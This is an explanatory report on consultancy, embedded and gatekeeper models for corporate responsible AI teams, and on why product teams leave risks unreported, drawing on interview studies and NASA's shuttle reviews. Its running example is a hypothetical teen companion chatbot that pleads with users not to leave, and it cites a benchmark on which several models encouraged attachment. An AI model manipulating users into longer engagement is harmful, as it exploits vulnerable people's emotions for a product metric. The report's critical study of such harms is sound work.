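# Consultancy, embedded and gatekeeper models for responsible AI teams inside companies

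## What are the three models, and how do they differ?

A responsible AI team works to find and reduce the harm that its own company's AI products may cause. These teams go by names such as AI ethics, fairness, and trust and safety, or frontier safety at companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their role in product development also varies widely. In the consultancy model, the team advises engineers who choose to consult it. In the embedded model, its specialists work inside the group that builds the product. In the gatekeeper model, a product cannot launch until the team or a committee approves it. The choice of model matters most for harms that nobody building the product has reported, because specialists cannot act on risks they do not know about.

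### What the teams do and where they came from

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work or work alongside it. The most common tasks in these studies are testing whether a system works worse for some groups of people than for others, making a model's decisions explainable, and documenting how its makers built and tested it. The people who do them include software engineers, data scientists, designers, policy analysts and ethics specialists.

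The review dates most technology companies' active interest in the field from 2018. At first, companies often had individual advocates but no team. Developers in the early studies came across bias by chance or tested for it after a public incident, and some companies told staff to respond to public calamities instead of looking for bias beforehand. Studies from 2023 onward describe dedicated posts, steering committees and risk thresholds that a product must meet before release. The change is incomplete, as more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work less priority than the rest of AI development. Most of the evidence is self-reported, with interviews the main method in 106 of the studies. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and two ran controlled experiments.

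Companies created responsible AI posts for several reasons. Many had made public commitments to AI ethics and needed someone to turn the principles into product changes. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) studied this job through interviews with 26 professionals. Legal concerns also played a part. At the recruitment company Randstad, the legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications of machine learning as early as 2018 and brought in the IT department, according to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). IBM's own researchers had found bias and a lack of transparency in AI systems. The early posts were loosely defined. Most participants in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) who had an official role could shape it themselves, which may partly explain why the same job title can mean an adviser at one company and a gatekeeper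 at another.

### From idea to launch

A product usually starts as a proposal. A product manager, who sets the team's priorities and allocates its time and resources, turns the proposal into a plan. Designers and engineers build a prototype, train a model or adapt an existing one, test it among themselves, and often release it to a small share of users before the full launch. After launch they watch how people use it and keep changing it. The company judges this product team of managers, designers and engineers largely on whether they ship products.

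A responsible AI team can enter at any of these points, and some enter before there is a product. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes technology and consulting firms whose central governance teams decide which AI ideas the company should pursue. Changing an idea is easy at that stage, but a week before launch the same change may mean new training data, a new design and a missed launch date.

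The launch date shapes everyone's incentives. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) found in interviews with ethics workers that companies reward what they can measure, that ethics is hard to measure, and that frequent reorganisations break up the working relationships that ethics staff depend on. About 80% of the product managers who answered the survey in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) had adopted at least one responsible AI practice in their use of generative AI, but the most common practices were modest. About 43% had taken a training course and 30% had tested for fairness or bias. In interviews, product managers said they favoured steps that did not slow the product down or need a senior manager's consent.

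### Five questions, three answers

Five questions tell the models apart.

| | Consultancy | Embedded | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact? | The product team, if it wants advice | Nobody needs to; the specialist already works in the group | The product team, because company rules require it |
| At what stage? | Whenever the product team asks | From early plans onward | At fixed checkpoints, above all before launch |
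| What may the team inspect? | Whatever the product team shows it | The group's meetings, data and test results | The product team's submission, plus anything the rules entitle reviewers to demand |
| Who makes the final decision? | The product team | The product team, with the specialist in the room | The responsible AI team or a committee |
| To whom does the team report? | Usually a central unit, such as research, policy or legal | Usually the head of the product group, sometimes a central team as well | Usually an executive outside the product group |

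The distinction in the last row is the least strict. A gatekeeper who reports to the head of the product group is still a gatekeeper, but is more vulnerable to pressure from that group.

To compare the three models, suppose a company is building a companion chatbot for teenagers that remembers what users tell it and talks with them about school, friends and moods. When a user wants to leave, the chatbot tends to plead with them to stay. This flaw is realistic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a benchmark of 368 prompts on which all four AI models tested encouraged attachment more often than they kept a distance. The same report notes that most AI safety frameworks cover false or toxic output but not harms that grow from an ongoing relationship between user and chatbot. The chatbot could therefore pass all the standard tests without the product team discovering the pleading.

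**Consultancy.** In this model, the responsible AI team advises when a product team asks, and the product team decides whether to act on the advice. Suppose a product manager is worried about bad language and books an hour with the specialists. They look at a slide deck and forty sample conversations that the product team picked, and they recommend a filter. One of them, who used to work with adolescents, asks what happens when a user tries to log off. Nobody knows, and the product manager decides the question can wait until after launch, as she is entitled to do. Without her worry about bad language, the meeting would not have happened. In interviews that Stanford HAI summarised, the researcher Ali found that real ethics teams had to cultivate relationships with product teams to get anything done, and that products might go out without their input.

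In the embedded model, a specialist joins the chatbot group in its first month. She attends the weekly meeting and reads logs of test conversations, and in the third month she notices the pleading. That afternoon she raises it with the engineer who wrote the chatbot's instructions, and the engineer could remove it in a day. But the product manager wants to keep it because it lengthens conversations, which is the group's target for the quarter. The specialist can argue, but the product manager decides, and the head of the group, who wants the target met, also writes the specialist's appraisal.

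In the **gatekeeper** model, the product team fills in an intake form about its product six weeks before launch, and the answers determine how much review the product gets. The team answers that minors will use the chatbot, so it goes to a full launch review. The committee finds the self-harm tests too thin and refuses approval until the team has done more. An adviser would not have had the power to refuse. But the form has no question about emotional dependence, and the product team has not mentioned any, so the chatbot passes at the second attempt and still pleads with users.

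Some companies have a launch review, meaning a required check before release, but let the product team overrule its findings. Such a review is in substance a mandatory consultation, so it does not make the reviewers gatekeepers.

### Learning of a risk and stopping it

In the chatbot's three histories, the teams differ in their power to learn that a risk exists and their power to stop it. The embedded specialist learned of the pleading but could not stop it. The committee had the authority to stop it but did not learn that it was happening. The advisers, by luck, were one question away from finding out, but they could only have recommended a change.

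Access to information and authority over decisions are separate powers. Giving a committee a veto does not give it more information, and a specialist seated among the engineers gains no authority from being there. A company can grant more than the basic model includes. For example, it might let a gatekeeper read test logs without asking, or give an embedded specialist a direct line to an executive who can delay the launch. Comparing real teams therefore requires checking each power separately, because a label such as "review board" does not show whether a team has either one.

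A responsible AI team's power to learn about risks matters most when the product team does not report them. These unreported risks come in three kinds, and the chatbot could produce any of them.

- **Not seen.** The engineers tested for insults and false statements. Nobody tried to end a conversation, so nobody knows about the pleading.
- **Thought irrelevant.** An engineer has seen the pleading and regards it as a matter of style, outside the business of a responsible AI team. The title of *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of practitioners' resistance to such work, records the same attitude ("RAI" is short for responsible AI).
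- **Kept back.** The product manager knows about the pleading, suspects that reviewers would object, and leaves it off the form.

These cases look identical from outside because the risk is missing from the form in each, but they need different remedies. A better question on the form might bring out the risk that the engineer dismissed. It would do nothing for a risk that nobody has seen, which someone has to look for. It would also do little for one that the product manager is hiding, which reviewers will find only if they can examine the product without relying on her account.

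### Where companies put the function

Most companies mix the models. IBM, for instance, has a central office for privacy and responsible technology, a board that decides AI ethics questions, and compliance specialists inside its business units.

Surveys give a rough picture of which department is responsible for AI governance. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) has the newest figures, from a survey of about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Stanford HAI reports that information security had primary responsibility at 21% of organisations, risk and compliance at 19% (up from 13% a year earlier), and dedicated AI governance roles at 17% (up from 14%). Data and analytics had it at 13%, engineering at 8% and legal at 6%. At 5% of organisations, no function was primarily responsible, down from 9%.

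The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* draws on an older survey of more than 670 people, conducted in spring 2024 by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Privacy teams led AI governance in 22% of cases, legal and compliance teams in another 22%, and IT in 17%. Different labels and samples probably explain some of the gap between the surveys, since McKinsey counts privacy under information security and the IAPP's members work in privacy. Stand-alone departments were rare, but 39% of respondents had an AI governance committee. The most senior person in AI governance most often reported to the general counsel or head of legal (23%), followed by the chief executive (17%). The figure for the chief product officer was 2%.

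So the person in charge of AI governance usually sits outside the product organisation, but this is limited evidence about the three models. Both surveys cover many industries, including organisations that mainly use AI built by others. Asking who has primary responsibility also misses embedded specialists, who may do much of the daily work without being in charge of anything. And a department's name doesn't show whether it can refuse a launch, since a legal team may hold a veto or only answer questions.

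Practitioners tend to favour a central team combined with some local management. For *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 12 experts whether companies should centralise the management of responsible AI. Half agreed, and 11 of the 12 wanted some mixture of central and local management. They argued that a central team can set a common standard, gather scarce expertise, save each business unit from working out its own rules, and be accountable for the result. McKinsey's *The state of AI* found that companies often fully centralise risk and compliance but share out the hiring of technical staff and the adoption of AI tools. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, 57% had fully centralised risk and compliance for AI, 30% had a hybrid and 13% left it to the business units.

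Some evidence links clear ownership to better practice. In the *State of AI trust* survey, organisations that assigned responsible AI to AI governance roles or to internal audit and ethics teams averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's four-level maturity scale, against 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable function. The scores are self-reported, and a company that takes responsible AI seriously would probably both appoint an owner and score well, so the gap does not show that appointing an owner raises the score.

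The magazine itself warns that unless a company spells out what a central team may decide, the team will have "the responsibility but none of the authority" it needs. Capacity is also a problem. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, argues that companies are adopting generative AI too fast for central reviewers to keep up. An overloaded team has to choose which products to examine closely, and if it uses intake forms to choose, it is relying on the product teams to say which of their products are risky.

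## Why do product teams leave risks unreported?

A reviewer who relies on a product team's own account will learn of a risk only if the team notices it, thinks it worth mentioning and is willing to mention it. Researchers who have interviewed and watched product staff have found failures at each of these steps. Research on NASA has also found that a team can report a fault openly and in detail and still leave its reviewers believing it is harmless.

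### Nobody looked

Developers may leave a risk unreported because they don't notice that they have made an ethical choice. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) draws on interviews with 40 developers, who had some authority to change their systems for ethical reasons but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. Whoever wrote the instructions for the companion chatbot may have thought of "keep the conversation going" as a choice of tone, and so would have seen no risk to report.

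Deliberate searching could make up for this, but few people in product work report doing it. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* surveyed 303 people, and 25.4% said they audited the generative AI tools they used. Only 14.2% reported adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It was the least common of the eight practices listed, and probably the one most likely to expose the chatbot's pleading.

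These figures don't measure the share of AI products that go untested. The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and only about half said they were product managers. The rest worked in product marketing, design, engineering and other jobs. The survey also covered everyday use of generative AI, and someone who uses a chatbot to draft advertising copy has little reason to test it with attacks first.

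The researchers also interviewed 25 product managers, all in the United States and most of them in technology companies. These interviews give a better idea of why people do not look for risks. One reason, according to a manager the researchers call Jae, is that "a lot of people don't know what to test." In the survey, 76.6% of respondents named a lack of clarity about what responsible use looks like as a challenge. The exact figure is doubtful, because 27.4% ticked "none" for the same question and the two shares add up to more than 100%.

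Product teams also leave risks unreported because they think somebody else has checked for them. Peter, another interviewee, said that a product had to pass through many teams and much bureaucracy before reaching the market, and concluded, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". The researchers heard this mostly from managers at larger, more specialised organisations, which are also the most likely to have a responsible AI team. Having a review team may therefore unintentionally encourage this thinking. For example, the chatbot's product manager could assume that the reviewers will find any serious problem, while the reviewers assume that she has listed the problems on the form, so nobody tests what happens when a user tries to log off. The study reports only that "a portion" of the managers thought this way, so it does not establish how common this is.

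Product teams also have reasons not to look for risks. Jae pointed out that promotions depend on shipping products, and 37% of survey respondents named a lack of incentives as a challenge. A product manager who orders a round of adversarial testing loses time to the testing, and loses more if the testers find something.

The researchers compared respondents' practices with four conditions at their companies: leaders who had expressed commitment to responsible AI, written principles, a policy on generative AI, and clear incentives. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of each practice change with each condition, and controlled for company size and industry. Leadership commitment, principles and a policy were each associated with higher odds of all eight practices, and incentives with higher odds of six. The two exceptions were protecting private data and documenting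 datasets and models, which a product manager can do without a budget.

The largest number in the results is an odds ratio of 14.44, for the link between having a generative AI policy and doing adversarial testing. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this as practices being "up to fourteen times more likely". Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 20% of people at companies without a policy do adversarial testing, their odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 3.61, which is a probability of 78%. People with a policy would then be about four times as likely to test. Fourteen times as likely would be impossible, because it would mean 280% of them test. If only 3% test without a policy, the same odds ratio gives 31%, or about ten times as many. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities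 only when the practice is very rare.

Since 14.2% of the whole sample did adversarial testing, the true multiple is probably between five and fourteen. That is still a large difference, but it depends on the answers of about 43 people. It also doesn't show that writing a policy leads to testing. The researchers suggest that some companies may introduce a policy and a testing programme together, as parts of one strategy.

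### Thought irrelevant

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* began as an attempt by Carnegie Mellon University researchers to improve the governance process at one technology organisation. They expected to work on its templates and checklists. Between April and November 2023 they sat in on three meetings of the governance team, eight project meetings and four sessions in which a governance specialist worked with a data scientist. They also interviewed five people and talked informally with two developers. In all, they collected about 22 hours of observation.

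The process was good by the usual standards. It had templates with step-by-step instructions, set workflows and training modules, and the governance staff coached people and followed up on their progress. But the data scientists mostly ignored it. One skipped the fairness and validation sections of a system design template and completed only the part on data sources, which she needed for her current task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made her. Another team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended.

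After several project meetings, the researchers also asked a data scientist directly what responsible AI concerns the project might raise. The data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

The researchers suspect that news coverage makes teams confident they have no risks to report. Stories about biased AI are mostly about gender and race, so someone whose model handles neither may conclude that responsible AI doesn't apply to their work, and never consider privacy or safety. This is conjecture, and the observations also fit another explanation, that project teams with client deadlines said "no concerns" to end the conversation quickly. The researchers could not record the meetings and saw little of what people said outside them. They also studied only one organisation, though colleagues elsewhere told them of similar experiences.

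Making the forms compulsory would probably have got teams to fill them in, but it might not have achieved much else, judging by the team that did its paperwork afterwards.

The researchers then tried to change this attitude in an experiment with 29 practitioners. People who think responsible AI is irrelevant do not volunteer for studies of it, so the advertisements mentioned only machine learning evaluation, and a screening survey removed people with a strong prior interest in responsible AI. Each participant filled in two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment template for one of their own projects. They completed the first part without help, and for the second they each saw two short AI-written stories about harm their system might cause.

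One group got plain stories, which a language model wrote from a single prompt. The other got what the researchers call sticky stories, which came from a longer series of prompts designed to find unexpected victims, reject the most typical plots, and add concrete detail and severe consequences. In one example, a company's maintenance software puts off repairs to the accessibility lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it.

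| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first part (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second part (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first part | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second part | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

These results do not support the tenfold gain in time given in the paper's introduction. The sticky group spent twice as long on the second part as the plain group did, and three times as long as it had spent on the first part.

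One participant, who worked on code generation, began by saying of responsible AI (RAI), "I don't really believe in it, to be honest", and finished the first part in two minutes without listing a harm. After reading the sticky stories, the participant conceded that a code generation model could work worse on code written by people who do not use English. "I didn't know that certain things fall under RAI," said the participant, who had thought of these as "just tool issues". The chatbot engineer who has seen the pleading and takes it for a matter of style is in a very similar position. Both need to learn that reviewers want to hear about something they already know.

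Everyone did the part without stories first, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the change between the two parts. The comparison between the groups is more trustworthy because both worked in the same order. But it covers only 29 people, each of whom spent about an hour thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which is not how people normally fill in a form. The researchers counted kinds of harm but did not check whether the harms were real or important. Two months later they wrote to 25 of the participants and got nine replies. Six were from the sticky group and described changes such as stricter data checks, but that is too few replies to show a lasting effect.

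The method is also limited because its stories start from the practitioner's own description of the system. A story might suggest that a companion chatbot could act clingy toward users, but somebody has to test the chatbot in conversation to establish whether it does.

### Seen and kept back

There is little evidence on deliberate concealment, because a manager who hides a problem from reviewers has little reason to describe it to a researcher. Most of the available evidence comes from people lower in the company who saw a problem and could not get anyone to act.

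In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were told to work on. They collected 115 survey responses in 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. One interviewee was working on software that decided whether a property qualified for insurance. He was told to round the GPS coordinates down, and he realised that this would wrongly deny some people cover. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

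Another engineer objected to an app that would track employees on their personal phones, and suggested switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. His manager agreed about the privacy problem but rejected the suggestion as too much work.

Both engineers reported the risk to the person above them, who did not pass it on. A responsible AI team elsewhere in the company would have received a form that listed no risks, although at least two people on the product team knew about the problem. One person who controls what leaves the team can therefore keep a risk unreported, even when others have raised it.

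Widder and colleagues found that concerns about bugs were easier to resolve than concerns about intended features, whole products or the company's line of business. In one case, an engineer found an apparent fault in simulations of construction cranes, and the company investigated at once and traced it to a data entry error. Several crane accidents had been widely publicised, and the company wanted its simulations to be right. A concern about the chatbot's pleading would be among the harder ones to resolve, because the pleading helps the group meet its target.

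Some engineers got projects changed without giving their real reason. A researcher who worried that a facial identification project would lead to surveillance persuaded his managers to switch to verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He told them that the team was too short of staff for identification. The product became less dangerous, but managers who heard only about staffing would not learn to ask about surveillance on the next project. Others left even less trace of their objections. One respondent, assigned to get past spam filters, deliberately built something that worked badly.

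Some engineers in the study moved easily from one job to another, as engineers are reputed to do, but others had families to support or depended on their employer for the right to stay in the country. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign worker's stay in the United States to a job, often have to find another job quickly or leave the country if their job ends. Hostile managers made it harder to speak up, but for some respondents friendly managers did too. One interviewee found it easier to object when working remotely, because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

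The study cannot show how common this is. The respondents chose to take part, presumably because they had a story to tell, and they were recalling events that had sometimes ended badly for them. Many of the systems did not involve AI, and only one interviewee was working for a large technology company at the time. In a separate survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo, more than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). But regret can come after the launch, so some of them may have had no concern to raise at the time.

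The engineers treated managers as the people to persuade. Earlier research similarly described product managers as "gatekeepers", meaning that they decide which ethical concerns get time and money, a looser sense than in the gatekeeper model. The product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* saw themselves differently, and the paper proposes the word "guardrails" instead, meaning that they uphold standards set by senior leaders rather than judge independently what is ethical. It notes that many interviewees left ethics to specialised teams or higher management, and that audits and adversarial testing seem to need backing that a product manager cannot supply alone.

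This claim relies heavily on product managers' own accounts of their responsibility, and anyone would find it convenient to believe that the responsibility lies higher up. The researchers warn against using their findings to expect less of product managers. Google funded the study, and a large technology company based in California circulated the call for interviewees among its employees and partners, on the promise that it would not see the data. People who hear about a study through their employer may be careful about what they say in interviews, although none of this makes the results wrong.

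A product manager can lack the power to get a risk investigated and still be able to keep it from reaching anyone who would investigate it. Ordering an audit takes money and other people's time, which the manager may not have. Turning down an engineer's fix or leaving a risk off a form takes neither.

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, define organisational silence as employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. They ask why this becomes the normal response across a whole organisation, rather than why a particular person fails to speak. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version for general readers, they trace it to two beliefs that employees come to share: that speaking up is dangerous, and that it makes no difference.

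Managers help create both beliefs. Many dislike criticism, particularly from subordinates, and respond by doubting the messenger. Employees notice this and talk to each other about it. If somebody objects to a plan and then misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events even if they were unrelated, so people who were never punished can also become afraid to object. Senior managers, meanwhile, hear no complaints and may assume that everyone agrees. Of the working MBA students Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85% had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. This research is more than twenty years old and none of it is about AI, but its account of silence fits the engineers' stories well.

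Fear and futility both keep employees silent, but they need different remedies. A confidential reporting channel may help someone who is afraid, but it offers little to someone who expects to be ignored. In a later set of interviews with 40 employees, the belief that raising an issue would change nothing was the third most common reason for keeping quiet, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. The engineer with the tracking app did not need anonymity, because he had already spoken and his manager had agreed with him.

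### Reported, but not as serious

Sometimes a warning fails even though nobody is hiding anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and later worked with the board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003. Both faults had appeared repeatedly on earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttles' booster rockets before the Challenger accident, and pieces of foam had struck the shuttles before one fatally damaged Columbia.

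Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that everyone at the agency knew about both problems, but people at the top did not realize how serious they were. She calls this structural secrecy, which she defines as the way "organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness" from those responsible for oversight. Since everyone knew about the problems, she rejects the obvious explanation that engineers or middle managers kept the bad news from their superiors.

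NASA's shuttle launch review had four levels, was adversarial, and was open to anyone. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) adds that the groups working on each component included engineers from different specialisms so that they would disagree, and they routinely did. But the higher levels of the review depended on these groups for their engineering data. A group would examine an eroded seal, conclude that the shuttle was safe to fly, and pass both its evidence and its conclusion to the next level, which used them as the starting point for its own assessment. Each safe return then seemed to confirm the judgement, and damage that would have alarmed a newcomer came to count as normal.

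NASA's internal safety staff could not correct this. They depended on the agency for funding and authority, and they could not run their own tests, which might have contradicted the engineers. An outside safety panel was more independent but visited only occasionally. Vaughan writes that a problem reached the safety staff only if the engineers had already defined it as serious.

Something similar could happen with the chatbot without anyone being dishonest. Suppose an early version asks users once whether they really want to leave. Conversations get longer, no one complains, and the team records the behaviour as working as intended. Later versions ask twice, and then plead with users to stay. When the product reaches a reviewer, the product manager describes it as having "re-engagement prompts within the expected range". An intake form makes this worse because it has room for the team's conclusion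 but usually not for the conversations behind it.

Reviewers had misjudged the risk behind the Challenger accident for years, but the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the danger was serious. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, they advised against launching below 53°F (about 12°C). Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The shuttle took off at 36°F (about 2°C), and seven people died.

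You can tell structural secrecy from fear by where people discuss a problem. Frightened employees discuss it with each other and go quiet when a senior manager comes in. NASA's engineers discussed the seal problem in the review, with charts. Telling them it was safe to speak up would have changed little in those earlier years, because they were already speaking and believed what they said. The safety staff needed money and access to run their own tests on the seals.

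## What can an advisory team find and change when product teams choose whether to call it?

NASA's safety staff depended on the engineers for their data, but NASA held a review before every flight. In the consultancy model, a review happens only if a product team asks for one. The advisers have to find a client, get access to the product, measure what it does and recommend a change, and then the product team decides whether to make it. A risk can be missed or left unfixed at any of these steps.

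Two interview studies address most of this question. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people and spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. Most interviewees were current or former ethics workers at technology companies, but four worked in machine learning and had no ethics role, so the study also includes the views of people outside ethics work. Ahlawat and colleagues conducted 26 interviews with staff of eight US companies between February and July 2023. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that mainly sell to other businesses.

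Both studies rely on what people remembered and were willing to say. Ali's team approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice from their employer. The interviews are also a few years old. The more recent studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues describe companies turning voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits, so some of the interviewees' employers may have stricter procedures now.

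### Finding a client

One interviewee in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues had worked on an ethics team with its own engineers, designers and product managers, but no product. Every other team in the company used AI, and the ethics team had to "go out and find the products to work with". Other interviewees looked for products by running workshops on fairness metrics, giving talks about well-known ethics failures, and getting to know people who might tell them what was coming. One researcher said the team relied on "folk knowledge" to learn which systems it should audit.

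The product teams that let ethics teams in usually included someone with a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare. Ethics teams also chose projects partly to win support. They favoured widely used products, where they could cite the number of people affected, and small problems they could fix quickly. This makes sense for a team that has to justify its existence, but a product manager's interest in ethics is a poor indicator of how dangerous the product is. Careless teams are probably underrepresented among the clients.

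Siva, a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues, "I haven't had the need to consult the fairness team." (All names in their study are pseudonyms.) He argued that a small team could not keep auditing every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He also said he had never noticed a fairness problem close to or after a launch, because the company was "well-managed". But academics had publicly criticised the company, including his part of it, several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

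Siva has a point about scale, but the consultancy model lets people like him choose which products get examined. A director who believes his products have no fairness problems has no reason to ask for help finding them.

Other product teams may not know that there is an advisory team to call. The same researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to estimate how common this is, and some of their companies may have had no such team.

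Product teams that did ask for advice often asked late. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that consultations went well when a product was still an idea, because they could influence its direction. But many requests came after a team had trained its model and was about to launch. Any serious recommendation then meant rushed work or a delay, and the ethics workers were usually told there was no time. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), based on interviews with 25 AI practitioners at a large multinational, describes a similar pattern, in which people mostly followed their own team's practices day to day and dealt with company-wide processes especially around launches and compliance reviews.

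Late requests also change the advice. One ethics worker in the 2023 interviews had learned to focus on fixes that a team could still apply at the very end, and spent little time recommending more thorough ones, such as collecting new data.

Reorganisations that cut advisers off from the people they knew could follow one another quickly. James, a doctoral student, had three different bosses during a three-month internship at a large technology company. He could not find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. He compared the constant reshuffling to the tests such companies run on small website changes, except that the company was experimenting on its staff. An adviser who relied on a manager's goodwill has to start again when that manager is replaced, whereas a launch rule can stay in force.

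### Getting access

A product team can agree to a consultation and still show the advisers very little. One product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that the ethics team tried to keep up with launch schedules, but product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret. An applied scientist said that product teams did not give ethics staff a programming interface that matched what users would experience, so the staff had to write their own scripts to scrape the data they needed to audit the product properly.

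Secrecy only partly explained why advisory teams had trouble examining models. Documentation was often poor, and sometimes nobody fully understood a model because the people who built it had left. Setting up good test access also takes engineering time, which product teams preferred to spend on the product.

In the chatbot example, the advisers saw forty conversations that the product team had picked. If they had used the chatbot for ten minutes, they might have found that it pleaded with users who tried to log off, because they would eventually have tried to log off themselves.

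### From measurement to decision

Ahlawat and colleagues found that advisers had much more control over measuring a harm than over fixing it. Measuring requires little from the product team, while a fix may delay the launch, remove a feature or lower a number the company uses to judge the team. One ethics team got a fairness metric built into its company's platform for comparing versions of a product, but an engineer there said that getting people to act on the metric was a separate problem.

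The applied scientist who described the scraping also recalled that the ethics team had three months before a major launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Such procedures give ethics staff more power in negotiations, according to the study, but a company can evidently have them and still commit to a launch before anyone has looked for harms.

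On a generative AI product, the same scientist's team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team refused because it saw allowing them as an exciting feature to sell, but it accepted more cautious settings in other parts of the system. Several of the study's most vivid stories come from this one person, so they may reflect one employer more than the industry.

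Interviewees often knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. But staff working on generative AI at different companies said that people inside the company already knew about some of the problems that dominated the news after a release, and that nobody had made fixing them a priority.

Organisational researchers call this kind of gap decoupling. A company may publish a policy that its staff do not follow, or the staff may follow it with little effect on the result. An advisory team that measured every product and changed none would be an example of the second. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. A single such recommendation is enough to put an auditor in the 80%, so the figure does not show how often this happens.

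Part of the trouble is that product teams want numbers. When one ethics worker recommended software for testing fairness, engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer in law or anywhere else. James, the intern, had the harder task of measuring the merits of slowing users down at a company whose business depended on keeping them engaged. To persuade anyone, he needed concrete evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by changing it, and he did not think he saw any while he was there. An adviser who wanted to remove the chatbot's pleading would face the same demand, because longer conversations are the group's target.

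Many of the advisers accepted this division of labour. They told Ahlawat and colleagues that their main contribution was accurate analysis, and that they lacked the background to decide on trade-offs. Even the scientist with the three-month deadline thought product managers should make the final decision, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed were less satisfied, and some wanted the authority to require changes before a launch.

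### Minimum viable ethics

Software companies often release a "minimum viable product", a bare version that they improve once people are using it. Ahlawat and colleagues coined "minimum viable ethics" for the narrow kind of AI ethics that survives inside companies when its advocates have little power. Their interviewees made progress when they could present a harm as a legal risk, a product defect or a public relations crisis, but other harms rarely got much attention.

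Legal risk was the most effective argument. One interviewee advised using the legal department as an arbitrator, because a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any number of unhappy executives. The researchers attribute this to the law making a vague threat concrete, with a named regulator, a possible fine and, probably more important, damage to the company's reputation. Authority must matter too, because an adviser who wins on legal grounds is in effect relying on the legal department's power to veto, which advisers lack.

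The drawback is that the veto applies only to matters the law covers. One interviewee's team had worked on transparency and explainability until the company moved it to compliance, and the interviewee felt that the work no longer served the people who would use the products. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when a fix would hurt the product and there is no legal risk in the near or medium term, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

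Appealing to product quality also has limits. Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics-related roles at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used words like "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She said she was there to help them make a better product. This approach can work well for a harm that annoys many users, but not for one that affects a few. When an engineer on a social media platform wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement, the product team objected that there was too little of it to move the team's main targets.

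Protecting the company can make a product worse for some people. If a team blocks outputs that contain certain identity terms, it avoids offensive answers, but it also removes the groups those terms describe from the product's answers.

In a crisis, companies briefly gave advisers real power, letting them change models quickly during elections or after bad publicity. Some of these emergency measures grew into longer projects. But harm has often already happened by the time advisers get this power.

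None of these arguments fits the chatbot's pleading well. Users who stay longer look satisfied in the data, and no newspaper has written about the pleading. Unless a lawyer finds a rule against it, the adviser can only argue that it is bad for teenagers.

### When a team asks for advice

The advisers in these interviews spent much of their time chasing reluctant clients. Advice is more likely to work when the client wants it, as in the Moral Imagination workshops at Google. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 70 of these workshops, which reached about 1,000 participants between 2019 and 2025. Lange, Keeling and their colleagues are present and former Google staff who developed the workshops themselves.

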